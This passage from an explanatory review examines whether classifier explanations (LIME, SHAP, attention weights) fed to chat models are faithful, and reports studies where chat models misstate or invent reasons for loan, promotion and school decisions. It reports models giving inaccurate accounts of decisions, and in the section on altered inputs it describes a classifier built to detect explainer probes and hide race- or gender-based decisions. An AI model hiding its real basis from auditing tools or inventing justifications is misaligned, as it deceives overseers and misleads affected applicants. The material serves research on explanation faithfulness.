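Dhaini and colleagues also tried the explanations that the models had originally given for their wrong answers. These are more faithful in one sense, because they explain what the model said. Across the five tasks other than GSM8K, accuracy was 4.7 points lower with them than with explanations of the correct answer. It was 17.7 points lower on Boolean logic but 3.5 points higher on ECQA. A classifier's reasons for a mistaken label would similarly be faithful to the mistake without helping the model find the right answer.

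### Explanations of a particular answer

Two studies from early 2026 come closer to the label-plus-reasons condition. In both, a language model reads another model's answer to one question, with or without that model's explanation, and predicts how the other model will answer a similar question. The explanation is about a specific answer in the prompt, and comparing the two conditions isolates what it adds to the answer alone. A prediction is correct if it matches the other model's answer to the second question, even if that answer is false.

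In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) used yes-or-no questions that need some background knowledge. For instance, a question about whether a cheetah could outrun a car might lead to one about a sports car. Explanations raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5's predictions by about 31 points and GPT-4.1's by about 15.

Those large gains came mostly from GPT-3.5 guessing far more often when it had explanations. It could decline to guess, but that counted as a wrong prediction. When it did guess, explanations raised its accuracy by less than three points on average. The 28 human participants had to guess every time. With explanations, their accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, while their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

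Hong and Roth also measured anchoring by counting how often the predictor repeated the other model's original answer, and looked separately at cases where that answer was wrong. With GPT-4's explanations, the predictors repeated wrong answers less often in 27 of 28 comparisons. The drop was between 20 and 30 points when a language model made up the follow-up question freely, and at most 15 points when the follow-up changed the original question in a set way, such as by replacing a key term or adding an if-clause that reversed the answer.

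This is relevant to the Quora test in SuperContext, where ChatGPT's performance fell almost to the level of a bad classifier. ChatGPT had only the classifier's labels and confidence scores, so it couldn't see what the classifier had misunderstood. An explanation in prose may contain a false fact or a bad inference that the reader can spot. A list of key words, such as LIME's output, reveals much less and may not have the same benefit. The anchoring measure also counts only repetition, and repeating the wrong answer would sometimes have been the right prediction because the other model would have made the same mistake again.

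Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran a larger test with more realistic cases. Eighteen models, from very small ones to GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, answered questions such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is likely to leave. Most cases were short descriptions made from ordinary tables of data. Five other models then predicted each model's answer to a second case, which in most datasets differed from the first in at most two features. The test used 7,000 pairs of cases.

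For all 18 models, seeing the explanation helped, by between 3.8 and 10.8 points. Since there is less room for improvement when predictions are already good, Mayne and colleagues also divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

$$\text{NSG}=\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}}-\text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1-\text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

The "normalized simulatability gain" is the increase in accuracy when the explanation is added, divided by the largest increase possible. If the explanation raises accuracy from 0.70 to 0.80, the gain is 0.10 divided by 0.30, or about 33 per cent. Across the 18 models, the gain ranged from 11.0 to 36.5 per cent. Averaged over models, it was 42.8 per cent on diabetes cases but only 6.0 per cent on moral dilemmas.

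This is fairly good evidence that a language model can learn something from reasons that it can't learn from the label. It's less clear that the reasons have to describe accurately how the label was produced. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The gain fell only slightly, for example from 34.2 to 31.2 per cent for the Qwen 3 models and from 30.2 to 28.0 per cent for Claude 4.5.

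They take the difference, which appears in all five families, as evidence that models have information about themselves that an outsider lacks. But explanations from a model that had only worked out why someone might give that answer provided around nine-tenths of the benefit. Different chat models may reach the same answer for similar reasons, in which case the borrowed explanations were roughly faithful too. This is less safe to assume for a small classifier, which can rely on quirks in its training data that no chat model would suggest as a reason.

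Between 5.8 and 15.1 per cent of the explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, and explained that it would avoid active measures when the numbers were equal. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve, though anyone who believed its explanation would have predicted that it would go straight again.

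## When are a classifier's reasons misleading before the chat model sees them?

A classifier's reasons can mislead in three ways, whatever the chat model then does with them. The invented review of the restaurant with the late table can illustrate all three:

| Problem | Example |
|---|---|
| The reasons are unfaithful | The word "seven" led to the label, but the prompt lists "service" and "waiter". |
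| The reasons are faithful, but the label is wrong | "Service" and "waiter" did lead to the label "influential", but nobody finds the review helpful. |
| The reasons are faithful and the label is right, but they answer a different question | The classifier correctly predicts votes because the review mentions "prices", but the manager needs to know why the table was late. |

A better explanation method would fix only the unfaithful reasons. Correcting a wrong label requires a better classifier, and the manager couldn't learn what went wrong that evening even from a perfect predictor of helpful votes.

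### Different reasons on different runs

Because LIME deletes words at random, two runs on the same message may produce different lists. *S-LIME* (2021) illustrates this with a classifier for breast cancer data. In repeated runs on one case, even the top three features changed order.

In *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, Burger, Chen and Le (2023) used LIME to explain the predictions of BERT and two similar text classifiers. They varied the number of damaged copies of each text from 1,000 to 7,000 and compared each resulting list of key words with the one from LIME's default of 5,000. On average, the lists were 82 and 84 per cent similar for two collections of texts, but only 71.5 per cent similar for film reviews. Longer texts need more copies, so a developer who uses too few gets less reliable key words.

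SHAP seems to be steadier. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, ran each method 50 times on each of 50 cases from four tables of data. They then compared the spread of scores for each pair of features:

$$d(p,q)=1-\frac{\int \min(p(x),q(x))\,dx}{\int \max(p(x),q(x))\,dx}$$

Here $p$ and $q$ are the distributions of two features' scores over the 50 runs. $d$ is 1 if the distributions never overlap, which makes the order of the two features reliable, and 0 if they are identical, which means the order is due to chance. Conti and colleagues count how many features, starting from the top, all differ from one another by at least a chosen amount. With a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees), SHAP's count was at least as high as LIME's in 74 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the data, while LIME's was at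 least as high as SHAP's in 0 to 36 per cent.

Unstable scores don't always change the text of a prompt. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, replaced people's exact ages with the midpoints of age bands before a random forest predicted their income. The prediction changed for at most 5.8 per cent of the 120 people. For 45 to 94 per cent, the prediction stayed the same but SHAP's score for age changed by more than random variation would normally explain. The top three features usually stayed the same, so a prompt that listed only those three would usually have read the same.

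That is less reassuring for messages, because Patel's data had 12 features and a review may have a hundred different words. In tests on artificial data, Conti and colleagues found that the reliable part of the ranking shrank as they fitted more features into the same range of scores.

Small changes in a customer's wording can also alter LIME's list of key words without changing the label. Burger and colleagues wrote a program that searches for such changes. In a message about a skin rash and joint pain, it replaced "gets" with "becomes" and "regularly" with "consistently". "Joint" fell from third place to eleventh, which would remove it from a list of five key words. Because the program searches for harmful changes, an ordinary rewording would probably affect the list less.

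### Altered inputs and deceptive classifiers

LIME and SHAP rely on altered inputs that may look nothing like the classifier's training data. For example, a customer wouldn't write a restaurant review with half its words missing. The classifier still scores it, but that score may reveal little about how the classifier handles real reviews. Running either method more times can't fix this, because the problem is in the inputs.

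Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed that someone could exploit this deliberately. They started with classifiers that decided entirely on race or gender, then trained a detector to tell real cases from altered ones. The combined classifier works as follows:

$$e(x)=\begin{cases}f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks real}\\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The classifier gives real people the biased decision $f(x)$, but it gives most of the altered cases that LIME and SHAP generate $\psi(x)$, which depends on a harmless feature. The table shows how often the harmless feature displaced race or gender at the top of the explanation. Slack and colleagues built one version of the classifier to fool LIME and another to fool SHAP, and the last column shows how often the SHAP version still made the original biased decision.

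| Data | LIME fooled (%) | SHAP fooled (%) | Biased decisions kept, SHAP version (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of reoffending | 100 | 84 | 91 |
| Crime rates by community | 100 | 100 | 75 |
| German loan applications | 91 | 85 | 80 |

The versions that fooled LIME kept every biased decision. SHAP was harder to fool, because hiding the bias from it meant changing up to a quarter of the decisions. Researchers have since worked on defences, including *SHLIME* (2025).

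A restaurant has no motive to deceive itself in this way, but a bank that buys its classifier from another company might have reason to worry. Even if nobody intends it, a classifier could behave differently on altered inputs than on real ones.

Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, argue that unfamiliar inputs do affect SHAP. They changed a few words to turn an illogical statement into a logical one, which also changed the answer of a small version of Google's Gemma 2. SHAP scored the changed words above the rest in only 12 per cent of the logical versions. Activation patching, which copies a model's internal values from one run into another to see what restores the answer, did so nearly 95 per cent of the time. The comparison favours patching because that method starts by swapping those same words, so it was very likely to rank them highly.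 The comparison also doesn't show that unfamiliar inputs caused SHAP's low figure.

### When methods disagree, and when they agree

A developer could run several explanation methods and look for a consensus. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (a different paper from the one that introduced AMPLIFY), Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) tested how often such methods agree. They applied six methods (LIME, SHAP and four based on gradients) to classifiers for two tabular datasets, a collection of news texts and a set of images.

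For the news texts, they compared each method's top 11 words, about a quarter of the average text. For most pairs of methods, fewer than one in ten of those words had the same position in both lists. This is a strict test, since the exact order may not matter in a prompt. But even two closely related gradient methods, which agreed better than most, shared only 61 per cent of their top words. On images, LIME and SHAP shared 95 per cent of their top regions.

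Practitioners know that explanation methods can disagree, but they have no settled way to deal with it. Of 25 data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 21 had encountered such disagreements. In 86 per cent of responses to a separate survey, participants either gave an arbitrary rule, such as using a favourite method, or said they didn't know what to do.

Two explanation methods can list different words without either being wrong, because they measure different things. A gradient shows the effect of a tiny change to a word's vector, while SHAP divides the score among the words. A prompt that only calls the words "keywords" leaves out this difference.

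Agreement between explanation methods doesn't prove that they are faithful either. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) trained a small classifier to predict sentiment from features inside GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, rather than from words. They explained the classifier's predictions with SHAP and two gradient methods, whose scores had correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with one another. When they changed the features and measured the effect on GPT-2, the scores had correlations of only 0.20 to 0.28 with the size of the effect and no reliable relationship with its direction. Some of this gap may have arisen because the scores explained the small classifier while the test measured GPT-2, which could use the same features differently.

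### The dispute over attention weights

Attention weights involve no random sampling or damaged copies, but they may not show which words mattered.

Jain and Wallace compared attention weights with gradient scores, mainly in recurrent networks, which read a text in sequence and mix information from neighbouring words into each word's vector. On their text classification tasks, the average correlation between the two ranged from 0.08 to 0.47. For a simpler model that doesn't mix neighbouring words, it ranged from 0.65 to 0.81.

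Jain and Wallace also changed the attention weights directly. In one negative film review, the classifier put much of its weight on "waste", in the phrase "what a waste of time". They found another set of weights that emphasised "was" instead, and the prediction stayed at 0.01. They argue that it is misleading to tell people "waste" was responsible if the classifier would have given the same answer while attending to "was".

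Wiegreffe and Pinter found the correlations convincing but objected to the altered weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen these separately for each text, after training, so no working classifier had produced them. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained whole classifiers to make the same predictions with different weights. The weights could differ, but not as much as Jain and Wallace's results had suggested. Wiegreffe and Pinter also found that some of the tasks hardly needed attention. On one set of news articles, giving every word equal weight lowered the F1 score only from 0.964 to 0.960, so that task provided little evidence about whether attention explains predictions. They also argued that another possible explanation doesn't make the original one false.

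*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asks why anyone who wants faithful word scores would use attention when other methods exist for that purpose. This seems a fair question for developers, although those methods have the problems described above.

A classifier's attention weights may reflect what drives its predictions in one setting but not in another, even when the design is the same. *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?* (2026) compares a fake-speech detector's attention weights with the effect of removing what the detector attended to. The correlation was 0.62 in one setting and −0.28 in another, where it was not statistically significant. The weights were stable in both settings, so a classifier can give the same reasons on every run without those reasons being faithful.

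### The same scores from opposite rules

Even accurate SHAP values can mislead. Suppose the restaurant's classifier gives a review a score of 0.10 if it contains neither "service" nor "waiter", and 0.60 if it contains either or both. For a review with both words, SHAP averages over the two orders in which they can be added. The first word added raises the score by 0.50 and the second adds nothing, so each word gets 0.25. But deleting just one of the words would leave the score at 0.60.

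Now suppose both words are necessary, so either one alone leaves the score at 0.10. Whichever word is added first contributes nothing and the other contributes 0.50, so each word's average is again 0.25.

| | Either word is enough | Both words are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Score with neither word | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Score with one word | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Score with both words | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| SHAP value of each word | 0.25 | 0.25 |
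| Effect of deleting "waiter" from a review with both | None | Falls by 0.50 |

SHAP is working correctly in both cases. A LIME-style linear model that weights all four versions equally also gives each word 0.25 under either rule. But someone who sees only these values might expect removing "waiter" to lower the score by 0.25, which is wrong under both rules.

The mistake would matter more in a loan decision. If high debt and late payments are each enough for a refusal, an applicant with both problems will still be refused after fixing only one. A chat model that sees two equal scores could easily advise paying off only the debt.

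This example also complicates the usual check for faithfulness, because deleting one word at a time would suggest that neither mattered, while deleting both would lower the score to 0.10.

### What a list of key words leaves out

A developer who reduces the scores to a list of words loses still more. Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, use a fuller format that shows what a list lacks. Their prompts include a table with each feature's SHAP value, its actual value, its average and a description. In one example, a classifier gives a football team a 55 per cent chance of winning a man-of-the-match award:

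| Feature | SHAP value | This team | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | 0.134 | 2 | 1.3 |
| Attempts | −0.051 | 8 | 12.3 |

A list would contain only "goals, attempts", leaving out that the low number of attempts counted against the award and that goals mattered more than twice as much. The table doesn't show interactions either, so it couldn't distinguish the two rules in the previous example. Li (2026) makes a similar complaint in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* about single scores, which show how much a feature matters but not for whom or in combination with which other features.

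Key words also leave out anything that isn't a word in the message, such as the review's length and photos in Shen's case. LIME scores only the words that are present, so the list can't show the effect of a missing word, such as when a classifier flags a complaint partly because the customer never says "thanks".

Repeated words also cause difficulty because LIME removes every occurrence of a word at once, as Burger and colleagues describe. The key word "service" therefore doesn't show which mention of the service mattered. If a review praises the service at lunch and condemns it at dinner, the chat model would have to guess which mention influenced the classifier.

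### Faithful reasons for a wrong label or a different question

In Burger and colleagues' example, the classifier labeled the message about a rash and joint pain "peptic ulcers". That label looks wrong because the quoted parts of the message don't mention the stomach. A faithful list of the classifier's reasons might still include "joint", because the classifier relied on it. The list could help a doctor notice the mistake, but a chat model that accepted the label might try to connect joint pain with ulcers.

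Shen's classifier was wrong about roughly a third of the reviews it flagged, so this would be a common situation there.

For the other reviews, why a review attracts votes is still different from what went wrong at the restaurant. A classifier could correctly rely on a complaint's length and photos, which wouldn't help the manager understand the problem with the cashier. The key words "service" and "waiter" were closer to the problem, but only by accident, because LIME selected them for their effect on a prediction about votes.

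Reasons can also depend on which of several equally good classifiers a company trained. Li simulated credit scores from a known formula and trained five kinds of model to predict them, all with low error. SHAP ranked credit inquiries first and length of history second for every model. But for three of them it ranked the share of available credit in use above the number of missed payments, and for the other two it reversed that order.

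Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when features are closely correlated, no ranking of their importance can be faithful to each trained model, remain the same after retraining and put every feature in order. They found unstable rankings in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets. For example, income and the ratio of debt to income often rise and fall together, so retraining with a different random seed could change which one appears more important. Each ranking may accurately describe its own classifier, but an applicant who asks why the bank refused a loan probably expects an answer that doesn't depend on a random seed.

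### Can unfaithful reasons be useful?

Unfaithful reasons can still be useful. Suppose "seven" led to the label on the restaurant review, but LIME wrongly names "waiter". The chat model may then write a better reply than it would have with the faithful reason, because the reply should apologize for the waiter's shrug, not the time of the booking. The faithful reason would be more useful to the developer, who would learn that the classifier relies on a quirk.

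Usefulness and faithfulness are therefore separate qualities, and Wiegreffe and Pinter ran an experiment that helps to show the difference. They took attention weights from a trained classifier and gave them to a simpler model that looked at each word without its neighbours. They compared these with equal weights, weights that the simpler model learned for itself, and weights from a classifier trained to make the same predictions while attending to different words. The F1 scores of the simpler model were:

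| Source of the weights | Diabetes (hospital notes) | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| The simpler model itself | 0.699 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| The original classifier | 0.753 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| The classifier trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original classifier's weights helped the simpler model on all three tasks, although the gain was small on short reviews. On both kinds of film review, the classifier trained to attend differently predicted about as well as the original. Yet the simpler model did worse with that classifier's weights than with no guidance, even though the classifier did use them itself. (On a fourth task, about anaemia, both sets of weights helped equally.) So an accurate classifier's weights can still be a poor guide for another model. However, the simpler model could learn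 to use the weights during training, while a chat model only reads a few words in a prompt.

Li makes usefulness an explicit goal. In Li's system, one language model writes explanations, another uses them to make predictions, and a third revises the instructions so that the explanations and predictions agree. Li reports better predictions than with standard methods. But "faithful" here means true to the patterns in the data, so an explanation could be faithful in this sense without describing how any existing classifier reached its decision.

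Defending unfaithful key words as useful removes much of the reason for using a classifier's explanations. If "waiter" is merely a sensible word to mention, the chat model could have chosen it without help. The *Self-AMPLIFY* results suggest the same, since Mistral did as well with key words it picked itself as with those from SHAP. An explanation method has a clearer advantage when the classifier has learned something that a reader of the message would miss, but the explanation must then be faithful enough to convey it.

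The classifier's reasons also have to be faithful when the chat model's job is to explain the classifier's decision. A restaurant's reply can be good even if it mentions the waiter for the wrong reason. But if a bank tells an applicant that debt caused a refusal when the classifier actually relied on the applicant's postcode, the explanation is false, and the applicant may spend a year paying off the debt without changing the decision.

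## Does the chat model repeat, distort or invent reasons?

A bank can also give an applicant a false explanation when the classifier's scores are accurate, because the chat model may misstate them in prose. This is hard to detect in a restaurant's reply, which needn't mention the reasons at all. Narratives are better evidence because they are meant to report the reasons, and anyone who has the scores can check the text against them.

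### Checking a narrative against the scores

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues automated this check in December 2024. They gave a chat model the four features with the largest SHAP values and asked for a narrative of about ten sentences explaining each feature's importance and which way it pushed the prediction. Without seeing the SHAP values, GPT-4o then listed each feature's rank, sign (whether it raised or lowered the predicted probability) and value, if given, from the narrative. A program compared this list with the original table.

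The football team's eight attempts at goal counted against it, so a narrative that presents them as a strength has the right value but the wrong sign. If a narrative swaps two features, the program counts two rank errors, which makes rank accuracy look rather worse than it is.

To test the checker, the researchers shuffled the SHAP values among the features before a chat model wrote 60 narratives, and the checker flagged all 60. It also flagged 8 of 60 narratives that the researchers had written. Seven of those 8 contained a mistake or an ambiguous phrase, so there was one false alarm among 53 apparently correct narratives. These are good results, but they don't show much about how often the checker would miss a single error, because shuffling four SHAP values usually creates several errors and the checker had to find only one.

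Each chat model wrote 60 narratives about football awards, loans and students' results, and the researchers repeated this four times. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy in the four runs (per cent):

| Writer | Rank | Sign | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.4–97.5 | 98.3–98.7 | 96.2–98.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.9–90.8 | 98.3–98.8 | 98.2–98.4 |
| Mistral Large | 83.8–86.7 | 98.3–99.6 | 98.1–98.9 |
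| Llama 3 70B | 82.0–82.9 | 96.2 | 99.4–100 |
| The researchers | 93.6–96.6 | 97.1–97.5 | 93.3–95.4 |

The chat models of 2024 were about as accurate as people on signs, better on values and mostly worse on ranks. They needed detailed instructions, though. With a shorter prompt containing the same data, their accuracy on signs fell from 96–99 per cent to 77–92 per cent.

Some mistakes are simple misreadings. *ContextualSHAP* (Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo, 2025) describes a program that sends SHAP charts and scores to ChatGPT. During development, ChatGPT sometimes confused the average prediction across the data with the prediction for the person in question. The researchers added definitions of the symbols to the prompt to prevent this.

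### Letting critics correct the draft

*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) used the same kind of check to correct narratives before anyone reads them. It started with 100 drafts by the open model DeepSeek-V3, chosen because they were the worst of four sets. About 30 of the drafts contained at least one error.

In the simplest version of the system, the checker tells the writing model which feature has an error and whether the error is in its rank, sign or value. The writing model still has the SHAP table, so it can look up the right answer and revise the text. Other versions add a critic that spells out the correction, and some add a coherence critic that looks for awkward or illogical writing. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in every role, the number of narratives with errors changed as follows:

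| Version | Original drafts | After one revision | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker only | 30 | 6 | 3 |
| Checker and critic | 30 | 13 | 9 |
| Checker and critic with fixed rules | 30 | 10 | 8 |
| Checker, critic and coherence critic | 30 | 20 | 28 |
| Checker, critic with fixed rules and coherence critic | 30 | 22 | 25 |

Claude did best with the least help, partly because the checker had trouble with vague wording. If a narrative calls one effect "slight" and another "minor", it isn't clear which is larger. When Claude was told only that a rank was wrong, it often rewrote the sentence to call the feature the "second most impactful", which the checker could read easily. When it got the critic's detailed instructions, it moved sentences around and left the vague words alone. A newer DeepSeek model did need the detail. It left errors in 14 narratives with only the checker, and in 5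 with the critic as well.

The coherence critic did harm because making a draft smoother can also make it less accurate. It might suggest grouping similar features, which changes their order, or reversing a feature's influence to match common sense. The original drafts sometimes had the same problem. In one student's SHAP table, a lack of family support raised the predicted chance of success, but the draft described it as a disadvantage.

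The drop from 30 to 3 probably makes the system look slightly better than it is, because the same checker guides the revisions and counts the remaining errors, and He and Martens did not look for errors it had missed. They did read the narratives it still flagged, and found that some were arguably correct.

### Five chat models explain 400 unfavourable decisions

Van den Bulck and colleagues reported the most informative and most recent study of narratives in November 2026. They studied narratives that five chat models had written in late October. Each model explained 100 unfavourable decisions from each of four datasets: refused loans in Germany, denied promotions in Saudi Arabia, compulsory remedial classes in Portugal and rejected applications to American law schools. The researchers invented the last three kinds of decision by attaching a consequence to a real prediction, such as a prediction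 that an employee would leave.

The researchers used three versions of each prompt. One stated the person's protected attributes, such as sex, age or race, another left them out, and the third changed one of them. The classifier had never used these attributes, and the prompt made that clear. xAI's model Grok 4.20 extracted the claims from each narrative. The researchers checked 100 of its extractions by hand and found 94 entirely correct.

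With the protected attributes stated, accuracy across the four datasets was as follows (per cent):

| Chat model | Value | Sign | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9 | 98.6 | 92.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8 | 94.4 | 90.6 |
| Mistral Large | 95.0 | 89.7 | 80.5 |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9 | 76.2 | 72.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5 | 71.2 | 72.5 |

Every model stated at least 90 per cent of the feature values correctly on every dataset, so copying numbers was not the main difficulty. In most rank errors, the model named the right three features in the wrong order. The two small models' sign errors are much more serious, because they could make an applicant think a strength was a weakness.

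In 86 per cent of these errors, the narrative presented a feature that had helped the person as a reason for the decision against them. The two small models made this mistake with 51 to 59 per cent of helpful features, compared with 3 per cent for Claude. These figures imply that roughly 40 per cent of the supplied features had helped. A program that called every feature a reason for refusal would therefore have got about 60 per cent of the signs right, not far below GPT-4o mini's 71 per cent.

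A bank might still choose a small model to save money, or to keep applicants' data private by running the model on its own computers. Van den Bulck and colleagues worry that applicants would then get worse explanations.

### Why the models changed the reasons

Sometimes a chat model followed a general assumption instead of the scores. In the classifier's scores for the Saudi data, one to five years of work experience always counted in an employee's favour. GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases, on the grounds that longer experience goes with stability and commitment. That assumption is sensible for employees in general, but the classifier hadn't learned it.

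The German loans contain several traps of this kind. Having no current account, no known savings or a "critical" credit history sounds bad, but each counted in the applicant's favour. Claude and GPT-4.1 described these factors correctly 80 to 94 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o mini never did. In one narrative, Claude explained that more than 40 per cent of approved borrowers had the same "critical" history, so it had slightly helped the application. The prompt included figures for approved applicants, which probably made the surprising score easier to accept.

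In other cases, a chat model distorted the facts to justify the decision. For a third of the Portuguese students, all three of the supplied features pointed towards passing. This could happen because a predicted 10 per cent chance of failing was enough to send a student to remedial classes. The prompt still required the model to explain why the student had to attend. An honest explanation would have had to say that the main features were all good but the student had still crossed the threshold. Mistral Large and Ministral often described the good features as risks instead. Students who had never failed a class were told that "your record shows you've faced challenges in the past".

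GPT-4o mini went further and misstated the data. It told Saudi employees who had received outside job offers that they had received few, and suggested that this might show a lack of confidence in their current role. "Few" was the usual answer among employees whom the classifier favoured, so the model seems to have taken the value from the comparison group and invented an explanation for it.

GPT-4o mini also invented a reason from information that the classifier had never received. When the prompt included students' health, the model mentioned it in 27.9 per cent of narratives for students in poor health and 1.8 per cent of those for other students. Nearly half of these mentions described health as affecting the outcome, although the prompt stated that the classifier had not used it. When the researchers changed only the health entry in healthy students' records to show bad health, the share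 of narratives mentioning health rose from 2 to 44 per cent.

### Errors that fall on some groups more than others

A chat model can apply the same mistaken rule to everyone and still serve some groups worse. In the Saudi sample, 53 per cent of the women had one to five years of experience, compared with 26 per cent of the men, so GPT-4o mini's mistake about experience affected women more. The model gave the right sign for the most important feature in 37 per cent of women's narratives and 70 per cent of men's. The gap by age was similar, with 34 per cent for employees aged 21 to 30 and 67 per cent for older ones.

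The altered prompts show that the age label didn't cause this gap. Presenting the younger employees as older left GPT-4o mini's accuracy almost unchanged, at 32 per cent. Leaving out the protected attributes didn't solve the problem either, and it made GPT-4o mini invent job offers more often (in 20 of 38 cases, up from 6). The accuracy of the values in women's narratives fell from 95.6 to 84.2 per cent.

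Claude and GPT-4.1 showed no significant group differences in accuracy, mainly because they made few mistakes. The content of their narratives did differ between groups. When Claude was given law school applicants' race, it added a disclaimer to 38 per cent of non-white applicants' narratives and 12 per cent of white applicants', saying that race and gender had played no part. Presenting the non-white applicants as white reduced the rate for them to 10 per cent.

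The disclaimer was true, but the narratives had a limit of 250 words, so it took up space that could have gone to the applicant's own situation. Non-white applicants' narratives covered 14.7 per cent of the features outside the top three when Claude was given their race and 28.0 per cent when it wasn't. GPT-4.1 wrote slightly less positively to boys than to girls, and relabelling girls as boys removed the difference.

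Only the two most accurate models, with the protected attributes left out, produced no significant difference between groups. The study used one prompt template and one narrative per case, so it could have missed smaller differences or differences that appear with other prompts. It also didn't test how applicants would understand the narratives.

### When accurate copying is the problem

A better chat model makes fewer errors in reporting the scores, but the scores themselves can be misleading. If a classifier relies on race but the scores attribute its prediction to a harmless feature, a narrative that reports them accurately will give that feature as the reason. The prose may also make this false reason more convincing than a table would. A system of critics like He and Martens's makes the chat model more likely to repeat the false reason, since the critics make the narrative match the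 table.

A high accuracy score also doesn't cover the whole narrative. Van den Bulck and colleagues rate Claude's explanation of a refused German loan as fully faithful. Claude correctly reported that the strongest reason for refusal was the applicant's request to repay over 48 months. But Claude also ended by advising the applicant to ask for a shorter loan, and perhaps a smaller one, because the amount was nearly double the average among approved applicants.

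The prompt contained no SHAP value for the amount because it wasn't among the top three features. Claude had the averages, but they don't show whether the amount counted against this applicant. The score for the loan's length also doesn't show that a shorter loan would have changed the decision. Both suggestions may well be good advice, but they are Claude's own, and the applicant will probably assume they came from the system that made the decision.

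The same applies to most of the "because" clauses that make a narrative readable. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues told the chat models to suggest why each feature might have had its effect, for instance that scoring goals makes a player more likely to stand out. A SHAP value contains no such explanation, so these suggestions can't be checked against the table.

### Testing chat models with false scores

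The same 2024 study directly tested the chat model with deliberately false reasons. The researchers reversed the order of the four most important features and flipped every sign, but left the feature values unchanged. In some cases, the table then implied that scoring several goals had reduced a team's chance of winning an award. A chat model that copied the table perfectly would have got every sign wrong, and one that made its usual number of mistakes would have got at most about 4 per cent of them right.

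The models gave the true sign in 15 to 31 per cent of cases, with Mistral Large doing so least often and GPT-4o and Llama 3 most often. They almost never restored the true order, with a rank accuracy of 1 to 6 per cent. This makes sense because the claim that goals hurt a team is obviously absurd, whereas a reader has no obvious reason to doubt that possession mattered more than fouls. In the student narratives, the most common correction concerned the number of classes a student had previously failed.

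The models passed on at least two-thirds of the false signs and nearly all of the false ranks. The remaining cases probably shouldn't be called fact-checking. GPT-4o mini also reversed the true scores for work experience, and in both cases it seems to have changed a surprising reason to fit common sense. This helps when the table is wrong but does harm when the classifier has learned something real and unexpected. The test did not measure whether the models warned readers that the table looked wrong, which is different from giving the opposite sign.

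The researchers measured how natural the invented justifications sounded using perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns a low probability to a string of words. When they rewrote 47 justifications by hand to be unreasonable, perplexity rose for all but five. But in narratives from the false tables, it did not rise consistently, and for two of the four chat models it fell. The chat models seem to have found natural-sounding explanations for false claims.

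### Following the wrong definition

In a related experiment, *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, June 2026) tested how wrong instructions in a prompt affect classification. Nine chat models, including GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3 and several versions of Llama, labelled online comments from five datasets as toxic, hateful or offensive. Some prompts gave the dataset's own definition of the category, and others gave one of six definitions written for different data. For example, a definition of hate speech that requires an attack on a particular group might replace one that covers any disruptive behaviour in a game.

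The models adjusted to the wrong definitions. Two narrow definitions made them flag too few comments, by about 7 and 12 percentage points, and the two broadest made them flag too many, by about 9 and 13 points. Their stated confidence hardly changed, averaging 87.0 out of 100 with no definition, 88.1 with the right one and between 85.0 and 90.6 with the wrong ones.

The wrong definitions usually reduced accuracy only slightly. The models scored 80.3 per cent with no definition, 82.0 with the right one and 80.0 on average with the wrong ones. With one wrong definition they scored 82.6 per cent, slightly more than with the right one. The wrong definitions all described related ideas that didn't match the dataset, and the models' own notion of toxicity probably limited the loss.

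Correct information did not reliably fix mistakes either. Definitions, examples and automatically improved prompts corrected only 34.8 per cent of the answers that the models had got wrong without help, and 20.8 per cent of those with a stated confidence above 90. Models that were easier to correct were also easier to mislead. One of the wrong definitions led Mistral Small to correct 73.7 per cent of its errors, but its rate of spoiling correct answers reached 21.0 per cent. It started with about 78 per cent of answers right, so at those rates it would fix about 16 answers in every hundred and spoil about as many.

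Casanova and colleagues take the models' stated confidence to mean something like "sure, given these instructions", and do not argue that the models should have known the definitions were wrong. It seems sensible to read stated confidence the same way when a prompt contains a classifier's reasons, although the evidence is indirect. A definition sets the model's task, so following it is reasonable, whereas a key word or SHAP value is a claim about one case that the model could in principle question.

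### Do people decide better with narratives?

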